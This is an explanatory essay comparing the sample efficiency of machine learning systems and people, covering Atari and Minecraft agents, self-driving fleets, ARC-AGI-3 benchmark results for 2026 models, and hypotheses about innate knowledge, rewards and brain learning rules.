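The other result comes from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), which combined five copies of BBF and averaged their estimates of each action's value. The paper reports that the mean of the middle half of scores, which excludes the highest and lowest quarters, rose from 0.84 for a single BBF to 0.96 for the ensemble, with about eight times the computation. A single network of roughly the same total size as the ensemble scored only 0.72 and took 14 times the computation. To save computing power, all three agents made only two updates per step, so they might do better with more updates.

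Machines can learn the harder games when they get more practice. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the full Atari collection within 390 million frames per game, or about 1,800 hours. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) made progress on ten of the most difficult games, especially Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its agent, Wayfarer, discovers skills that take many steps, such as crossing a room, and can choose each one as a single action. In the earlier example, an agent had a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on ten correct moves in a row. With a skill that covered all ten, it would need to make only one correct choice. Wayfarer still played each game for 200 million frames, as much as DQN did.

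Machines now need about as much practice as a person on games that award points often, and hundreds of times more on the hardest games. People start with an advantage that isn't counted in their hours of practice, because they already know what ladders, keys and monsters are. But general knowledge of the world does not yet make a model good at Atari. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models that work with both text and images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A specialised reinforcement learner was available for 16 of the games, and it came first in 14 of them. Companies have since released stronger general models.

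### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test, because each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world and finding a diamond takes a long chain of steps. The player has to collect wood, make tools and use them to get the materials for better ones. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds without any human examples, and every copy that its designers trained did so within 100 million steps. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so that is up to 1,400 hours of play. (The 20 minutes is how long the task takes someone who already knows the game, and does not include the time it took to learn.)

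Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, then removed practice in the real game. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the video, given the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would reach a goal, such as making a particular tool. Finally, it improved on what it had imitated by practising inside its own world model. It was able to obtain diamonds in the real game without ever having played it before. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in a row, and no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone. OpenAI's VPT, which also learned from recordings, did worse with 100 times as much data.

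When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings, the world model still learned most of what it needed to predict the actions' effects. This matters for tasks like household chores, where video is plentiful but nobody has recorded what each muscle did.

Dreamer 4 is still less efficient than a person. Watching 2,500 hours of Minecraft at 40 hours a week would take more than a year.

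### Does imagined practice count?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks these savings are mostly irrelevant to comparing machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself. Suppose someone showed that AlphaZero needed a real simulator for only 100 of its 40 million games, to learn the rules, and could have played the rest "in its head". Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He accepts that imagined practice is useful to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data.

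He also argues that people, unlike machines, cannot add imagined practice on top of real experience. Someone playing chess in their head or remembering an embarrassing moment from school has mostly stopped paying attention to the world, so the imagined experience replaces some real experience.

Another commenter replied that people might unconsciously run mental simulations, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than real time. Byrnes said he didn't find this plausible but had no time to explain why. There is some evidence that brains do something similar. In hippocampal replay, which the LessWrong post cites, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, repeat patterns of activity from earlier experiences.

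Replay seems unlikely to make up the whole difference, though. To match AlphaZero's 40 million games, a devoted Go player with 180,000 lifetime games would have to imagine about 220 games for every real one, or one every 39 seconds, day and night, for fifty years. That would require unconscious play far faster than anyone's conscious play. Byrnes also seems right about computation, since an imagined game uses operations just as a real one does. Real experience is the better measure for someone training a robot that breaks when it falls, but a world model that cuts real practice from 1,000 hours to two may not reduce the number of operations.

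### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the gap, and one of the hardest to measure. Patel says a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice, and Byrnes says 30, which is 600 to 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving system. The fleets have therefore driven roughly 200,000 to 17 million times as far as the teenager.

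These fleets may have driven many more miles than their systems needed to learn from. Waymo's cars drove most of these miles after they were already good enough to carry passengers. The companies also want their cars to be safer than newly qualified teenagers, who are not especially safe drivers.

The more common objection is that the teenager has already spent years learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to steer a bicycle. Patel replies that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles would take 3,600 times that long to drive, which fits his estimate, but Waymo's 200 million would take only about 70 times as long. Waymo has also trained its system on billions of simulated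 miles, and counting those would bring it closer to Patel's range.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's data is unfair, and proposes a fairer test. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

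The LessWrong post attributes much of the difference to the small size of the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most. A brain has about 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many, and bigger networks generally need less data. Both companies already train their systems inside world models, so a lack of imagined practice can't explain the difference. The post gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could match a human driver after about two years of varied real driving. But two years of continuous driving is about 600 times as much as the teenager's lessons, and the post acknowledges that learning the way a person does would take a few ideas that nobody has had yet.

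The memory limit also applies only to the network that goes into the car. A company could test the explanation directly by training a much larger network in a data centre and seeing how many miles it needed, but the post cites no such experiment. Patel's other example is robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while machines trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still cannot do complex, open-ended work with one. The person and the program use the same arm, so the arm does not explain the difference. However, the person has spent a lifetime using their hands, so this comparison too does not show how much of the difference comes from earlier experience.

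## Can a trained model learn a new task from as little experience as a person?

People bring earlier experience to a new task, so the comparison is fairer if the machine has some too. One can compare an experienced person with a trained model and count only the experience each needs to learn the new task.

### Learning from the input

After training, the developer normally freezes the model's parameters, and all users run the model with the same parameters. The model can still adapt to new information in its input, which researchers call in-context learning.

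Suppose a programmer gives a model one page about an unpublished software library. According to the page, `pick(items, n)` returns the nth item from the end of a list. If the programmer asks for `pick([red, green, blue, grey], 2)`, a good model answers "blue", and it can then use `pick` correctly in a longer program. The model needed only one sentence, as a person would, but none of its parameters changed. It computes each new token from everything in its input, which includes the sentence about `pick`. In a new conversation without the page, it would not know what `pick` does.

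Models get this ability from ordinary training. Text often defines a term and then uses it, so a network predicts what comes next more accurately if it looks back at the definition. Learning to look back takes billions of tokens, but the trained network can then learn quickly.

### Games that come without rules

A learner with documentation can read the rule, but in many unfamiliar situations a learner has to find it by trying things. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with 135 small puzzle games. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop that measures how far AI systems fall short of people at learning new things.

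The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help as they do in Atari games. Nobody tells the player the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys and flowers, so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents. This removes much of the advantage that people have in Atari games from already knowing what objects such as ladders are for.

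The foundation tested the games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 games the foundation has published, of which 145 (42%) succeeded.

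The score depends on the number of moves. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of moves among the people who completed it, h. A model that completes the level in a moves gets

(h / a)²,

up to a limit a little above 100%. Squaring the ratio makes extra moves expensive. If the median person took 20 moves, a model that took 40 gets 25%, and one that took 80 gets 6%. After five times the human number, the foundation stops the run. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first is worth 1/21 of the score and the last is worth 6/21. Only moves in the game count, and a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

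### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, and the leading models from OpenAI and xAI scored 0.2% and 0.1%. Completing only the first level of every six-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have earned nearly 5%. So the models were either failing even first levels or using many more moves than people do.

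By July the best score was 30.2%, by Anthropic's next major model (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of what the model keeps from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setting, the model keeps only the notes it has written. In the other setting, OpenAI's software preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which outsiders cannot read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

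OpenAI had already noticed the effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setting. With its reasoning preserved, Sol completed all six levels, as did 8 of the 11 people who tried the game.

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the setting that preserves reasoning is closer to how they play. The standard setting is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. Comparing scores across the two settings exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the setting that preserves reasoning with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard setting,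 the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large jump for two months.

| Model | Released or tested (2026) | Standard setting | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
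| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the setting. Fable's standard score is lower, which implies that the 97.7% is from the other setting. The ability is far from universal. In the same table, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic released in October, scored 2.8%.

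Astra also needed less experience than people did. At its highest reasoning setting, with its reasoning preserved, it took fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that the leading models either fail to work out a game or, once they have, play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even once they could win.

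The 51.7% probably overstates Astra's advantage as a learner. The participants were paid for finishing games, with no bonus for saving moves, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. They might have used fewer moves if the foundation had paid them to. On the other hand, the human figure leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. Astra probably learned these games from no more experience than a typical person needs.

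### Thinking in place of trying

Astra needed few moves because it inferred a lot from each one. In one game it invented a shorthand for the moving parts and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation. These notes form a world model like those of the Atari agents, except that Astra wrote it in symbols during play and needed no training on the game.

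*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) describes software built by Zeng, Wang and colleagues that makes a model work this way. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and revises the program if they don't match. It also plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game. Rejecting a wrong theory this way can take a lot of computation but no further moves, because the record of past moves is enough to refute it.

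The software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 published games from 13% to 95% without changing the model's parameters. But those games are easier than the hidden ones, and Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Computation also can't replace every move, because in an invented game nobody can deduce what a key does until someone presses it.

According to the foundation, Astra's runs cost between about $17,000 and about $50,000 each. Every run covered the 55 hidden games the foundation uses to test commercial models, and the table shows the cost of each run divided by 55.

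| Reasoning setting | Score, standard | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost per game, standard | Cost per game, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $679 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

People received about $13 per attempt before bonuses, or roughly $35 per solved game, assuming a 42% success rate. The foundation also calculated what a brain's energy would cost as electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game for about nine games.

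By that measure, Astra's cheapest run cost about 470,000 times as much per game as a person. But this compares a retail price, which has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as power, with the cost of electricity alone, so the real difference in energy must be much smaller. The prices also do not show how many operations Astra performed.

A learner can use computation to reduce the experience it needs, but it wastes both if it keeps losing its conclusions. The table shows that Astra's efficiency did not come simply from using more computation. With its reasoning preserved, Astra cost less at higher reasoning settings, presumably because it wasted fewer moves and every move needs another run of the model. Preserving the reasoning also raised its score and, in games it solved both this way and in the standard setting, reduced the tokens it used by 49%. Even with the reasoning setting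 at "none", it scored 96.7%. Much of the computation in the standard setting therefore seems to have gone on working out the same things again.

### Practice before the test

Counting moves leaves out any practice a model had in training. The foundation suspects that leading models trained on many puzzles resembling its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those tests, the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation's evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' colour code, where 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt never mentioned it. A company could also generate a vast number of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them.

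To make this less useful, the foundation gave the hidden games different mechanics from the published ones. Its analysis of Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. If OpenAI did, Astra still had to discover the rules of each hidden game for itself, but its speed would be weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks of other kinds. (Many of the human players had presumably played video games before, too.)

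The foundation says that Astra's result does not make it artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games are deterministic (the same move in the same position always has the same result) and that their rules and goals are closed-ended. Work is rarely like that. A manager may not know exactly what a good report would look like, and may find out months later that the one they approved was wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work tasks. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score almost perfectly on the games. Hong tested performance rather than learning, so the models may have fallen short for reasons other than poor learning.

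### Adding a skill by training

When a model can't do a job well enough from instructions, its developer can train it further, which is called post-training. Patel says this still takes far more experience than a person needs. He says each skill, even one as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files, requires at least hundreds of human experts to write example answers and marking criteria and explain their reasoning.

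Patel also says that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. In a common method called GRPO, the model produces many answers to the same task, a checker scores them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. If every answer fails, none is better than average, so training has nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has only a 63% chance of at least one success in its first 500. This is one reason to train the model on experts' examples first, since imitating them makes success common enough for GRPO to work.

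Patel's evidence is mostly job advertisements and the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on such data. It shows what developers find worth buying, which may be more than a model needs to reach a person's level. As Patel notes, a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so it can afford to hire hundreds of experts for a small gain in reliability.

He probably exaggerates when he says that a trained model needs the equivalent of 100 professors to learn a new programming language. As the `pick` example shows, a model can start using an unfamiliar interface after one reading. But documentation covers only what somebody has written down. A lawyer learns what makes a securities filing good largely through practice and correction, and teaching a model that kind of judgment takes experts and repeated attempts.

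The foundation's paper makes the related argument that today's models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. But human reasoning does depend on it, since someone who has never studied tax law can't reason well about it either. Unlike today's models, though, a person can acquire that knowledge on the job.

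### Learning that lasts

People also remember what they learn on the job. Someone who finds out in their first week that one supplier's invoices need a second signature will usually remember it six months later, along with hundreds of similar details. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this long-term memory. Each participant played a game once, and the foundation did not bring people back later to see what they remembered.

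A model can save notes in a file to read at the start of the next session, and it can also save programs. When the foundation gave Astra a computer to use in a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. Astra could reuse such programs in a later session without working out the game again.

Records grow, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once. One ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so a hundred screens contain more than 400,000 values. Alexis Fox and co-authors let a model search its complete history with code instead of rereading all of it, and Faisal reports that this won first place for papers in the foundation's 2026 competition. Notes and searchable records work well for facts like the rule about invoices. They are less suited to skills that people find hard to put into words, because a note contains only what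 its writer could express.

The alternative is to keep changing the parameters after training. Some entrants in the foundation's competitions do this for a single puzzle, by training the model briefly on the puzzle's few examples before it answers. In 2024 this method, called test-time training, reached 53.5% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. So a few examples can be enough to change a model's parameters usefully, at least for one puzzle.

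Doing the same through months of varied work is harder, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A company would also have to store separate parameters for each customer, or merge what the model had learned from all of them.

The best models are therefore now as good as people at working out a new, self-contained task within one session, but they remain far less efficient than people at turning experience into lasting skills.

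## Why do people need less data?

People might need less data because they start out knowing more, because they have a better learning rule, or because they choose what to learn from. Brains also have far more connections than today's networks, which may help. These explanations overlap, and the evidence for them differs a lot in quality.

### What people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much familiar-looking objects help people learn a game. In their platform game, the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They made versions that looked or worked differently but had the same underlying structure and the same shortest route. They recruited 120 new people online for each version and did not explain the goal to them.

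| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gravity pulls sideways, or arrow keys reversed | about 3 | – |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
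| As in the fifth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Many others gave up, so the true slowdown may be larger than the elevenfold slowdown in the table.

The altered games might just have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learner on a smaller game. The learner did about as well when the game hid what objects were, where they were and which surfaces could support the player. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network processes a pattern the same way anywhere on the screen.

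However, the experiment suggests that prior knowledge explains only part of people's advantage over machines. On another small game, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the machine about 4 million. At the same rate of play, the 20 minutes people needed on the larger game with hidden cues is about 60,000 inputs. Hiding the cues therefore accounts for a factor of about 11, but the machine still needed more than 60 times as many inputs as people did, even though its game was easier.

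That remainder could come from a better learning algorithm, or from knowledge that the experiment didn't remove. Players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The machine also used an algorithm from 2017, and later algorithms learn from much less play.

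Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In a game with hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a machine the same knowledge

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and built some human knowledge into a machine. Their program, EMPA, starts with the idea that a game contains several kinds of object, some of which move, chase or flee. When two objects touch, one may push, destroy or pick up the other. The player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. EMPA has to work out which of these rules apply in a new game, and it scores each possible set of rules by

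p(rules | play so far) ∝ p(play so far | rules) × p(rules).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so a set of rules becomes more probable when it predicts what happens better than other sets do.

With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, but 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one, because 2^125 is about 4 × 10^37. EMPA also assumes that objects of the same kind always behave the same way, so it can learn what every spike does by touching one. A randomly initialized network has none of this built in, and training has to adjust a huge number of parameters.

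Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games in which every object was a plain coloured block. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / moves taken).

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 1,000 times on 45 of those. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA and the median person solved all five levels in under 1,000 moves, while Double DQN took 250,000 moves to solve two.

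So a machine can match people on these games using Bayesian inference, which is centuries old, rather than a new learning algorithm. But the comparison doesn't show that knowledge alone explains the difference, because EMPA also plans ahead, chooses its experiments and receives a list of objects instead of a picture. The rules it considered were written in the same language as the games, so the correct ones were almost always among them. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely.

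Researchers wrote EMPA's knowledge by hand, but a machine can also get such knowledge from data. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model helps a Bayesian procedure find hypotheses written in a mix of words and code. The system reproduced how people learn from sparse evidence, including typical biases such as anchoring on an early idea. Language models alone and older Bayesian models failed at the tasks, behaved unlike people or needed far too much computation.

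The language model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, though, and the totals for a 20-year-old already include the experience of childhood. Childhood learning can explain why an adult masters a new game in two minutes, but it can't explain why people need so much less data overall than a training run uses. People would have to be born with useful knowledge or get more out of their experience.

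### What fits in the genome

Some of the knowledge appears very early. According to the research that Dubey and colleagues cite, babies have a basic notion of objects by two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and become fast at recognising particular objects only at 18 to 24 months. The knowledge that appears earliest was also the most useful in the platform game, which would make sense if evolution supplied some of it.

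People sometimes compare evolution to the pre-training of a language model. The genome limits how far this comparison can go. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits ≈ 750 megabytes.

(Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size at one byte per base pair.) Only part of the genome concerns the brain. Much of its working content keeps cells alive, and people share a lot of it with yeast.

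At two bytes per parameter, the genome's 750 megabytes would hold 375 million parameters, while the largest models have trillions. Identifying one of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so listing the target of each of its 10^14 synapses would take about 460 terabytes, far more than those models and roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more.

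Evolution therefore can't have stored a trained network connection by connection, but it could have stored rules for growing one. A short program can print a multiplication table of any size. Similarly, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), the genome specifies a developmental process that builds a brain able to learn.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that animals learn rapidly because their brains start out highly structured. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) cites spiders that build webs and whales that swim soon after birth as examples of innate ability. Engineers have imitated the genome's role with a small neural network that generates the connections of a much larger one.

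Such compression works for regular patterns but not well for thousands of unrelated facts, such as the words of a language, which nobody could inherit anyway. Pre-training gives a language model both facts and general methods, while evolution can only have given people something like the general methods.

General methods may take up very little space. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, changed only the shape of the simple functions that a network applies to its internal signals. They learned these shapes on one set of data, stored them as 128 numbers, and trained new networks with them from scratch. This improved learning on all seven datasets they tried when they used the same kind of data both times. The gains were modest, such as 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on a mixture of mathematics questions, and the networks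 had at most 120 million parameters. The genome has room for over a million such sets of numbers, but it is unknown how much a better set would help a large model.

### Does evolution's work count?

Evolution's contribution, if it counts as data, is at most 750 megabytes, which is similar to the text of everything a person hears by age 20 (200 million words at about six bytes each is 1.2 gigabytes). Adding it would roughly double the human total and hardly change the ratio of machine to human data, which is in the tens of thousands. However, a megabyte that evolution selected over hundreds of millions of years could be far more useful than a megabyte of conversation, so this calculation probably understates what people inherit.

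Counting evolution's computation, which Cotra put at 10^41 FLOP, has the opposite problem, because evolution was a blind search that engineers don't have to repeat if they can work out a good design directly. Engineers also search for designs. A language model's training compute excludes the decades of failed experiments that led to its architecture, just as a brain's lifetime compute excludes evolution, so it would be inconsistent to count the search for only one of them.

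The computation used in the search also matters less over time, because people can reuse the results. Every child inherits the results of evolution without repeating the search, and every training run that uses a published architecture reuses the results of earlier research. Evolution's computation belongs in a forecast to the extent that engineers would have to search for what the genome contains, but not in a comparison between one person's learning and one training run.

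### Innate rewards

Adam Marblestone thinks the most important part of the genome may be a set of instructions about what to learn. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said that AI researchers favour mathematically simple training goals, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may instead have given different parts of the brain many specific goals, which switch on at different ages and act as a curriculum.

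Evolution could not have prepared people for podcasts or driving tests, so such goals have to connect to things that people learn about later. Marblestone uses a theory by Steven Byrnes to explain how this could work:

1. An old part of the brain has a crude detector for small, dark things that move quickly towards the body. It makes the person flinch, which feels bad.
2. Another part learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance.
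3. This predictor can use everything the person has learned about the world, including words. It therefore comes to respond to the idea of a spider as well as the sight of one.
4. Someone who hears "there's a spider on your back" is then afraid, although evolution supplied only the crude detector.

The same mechanism could make people care about the approval of an expert they have never met. That would help them learn, because someone who wants to imitate a skilled hunter doesn't have to discover how to make a spear. Such rewards would also take up little space in the genome. Patel compares each one to a line of computer code, and a thousand such lines would easily fit.

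Some indirect evidence comes from mice. Researchers have found many more distinct types of cell in the regions that seem to produce innate responses than in the cortex, which does much of the learning. Marblestone suggests that this is because an innate circuit needs special cells that recognise each other, while a learning system can repeat a few types. This would mean that much of the information from evolution goes into rewards and reflexes. Marblestone calls the idea a hunch, and the evidence doesn't show how much faster anyone learns as a result.

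Curiosity is one innate reward that engineers have already copied. Dubey and colleagues tested a standard reinforcement learner on the small version of the platform game, where the only reward came at the end, and found that it was nowhere near finishing after 10 million moves. A learner with an extra reward for curiosity could finish. But on their other small game, the curious learner still needed over a thousand times as many inputs as a person, so adding this reward alone leaves most of the gap between machines and people.

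### Skills too new for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks evolution explains some skills much better than others. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he accepted that evolution probably helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement, which even squirrels need to be good at. He says that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety.

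But our distant ancestors didn't need to write software or do algebra. Sutskever argues that evolution can't have prepared people in detail for these skills, so if people learn them reliably and from little data, they may have "better machine learning, period". He says he has ideas about the principle involved but can't discuss them openly.

This is a good argument against a built-in module for algebra, but a weaker one against inherited abilities that are useful for almost everything, such as keeping track of objects or understanding what someone wants. People can often do a new task correctly the first time someone explains it, and *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) suggests that evolution gave them a tendency to turn instructions into actions. That tendency would help with programming as much as with toolmaking. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with predictions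 for others to test.

People also don't learn mathematics very quickly. School takes more than a decade, and the textbooks contain methods that took mathematicians centuries to find. Still, a student works through far fewer problems than a model does in training. Sutskever's argument therefore still points to a human advantage, which could come from either a very general inherited ability or a better learning rule. The two are hard to tell apart, because a learner that starts with good general assumptions will look like one with a better rule.

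### Is the brain's learning rule better?

Backpropagation is the usual way to find the slope that gradient descent needs. It starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change to each parameter would change the error. Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains can do exactly this, partly because it needs separate phases for acting and learning.

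*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different rule, prospective configuration. The network first infers what its activity should have been, then changes its connections to make that activity more likely.

Suppose a kettle on a stove makes someone expect steam and a whistle, and one day the whistle is broken. Backpropagation would weaken all the connections behind the wrong expectation. Some of these connections also support the expectation of steam, so the learner would expect less steam too and would have to relearn it. With prospective configuration, the network would first settle into the correct state (steam but no whistle), and its connections would then change in a way that preserves the expectation of steam.

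A rule like this could reduce the data needed by making new learning interfere less with earlier learning. But brain-inspired rules have not yet beaten backpropagation at training large networks, so there is no evidence that they could reduce the data needed by a factor of a thousand. The brain may not use a very different rule anyway. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) presents a model of cortical circuits that approximates backpropagation while learning continuously, without separate phases.

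Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, has suggested that it may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he pointed out that language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Backpropagation might therefore be better at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections.

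This is compatible with brains being better at learning from few examples. Hinton's comparison is about knowledge per connection, not per example, and GPT-4 knew more partly because it had read more. A brain has about 100,000 synapses for every second of a 32-year life, while a language model typically has several tokens of training data for every parameter. The best learning rule for a system with many connections and little experience may be a poor one for a system with few connections and a lot of data.

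The most direct test is to give an animal and a network the same experience. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used data from chicks raised seeing only one object, a virtual shape that turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In their second week, the chicks could recognise the shape from 11 new viewpoints. Pandey and colleagues simulated the chamber, recorded 80,000 images from a virtual chick's viewpoint, and trained vision transformers on them by gradient descent. These networks had no built-in knowledge of objects or space, and learned by treating images less than a third of a second apart as similar.

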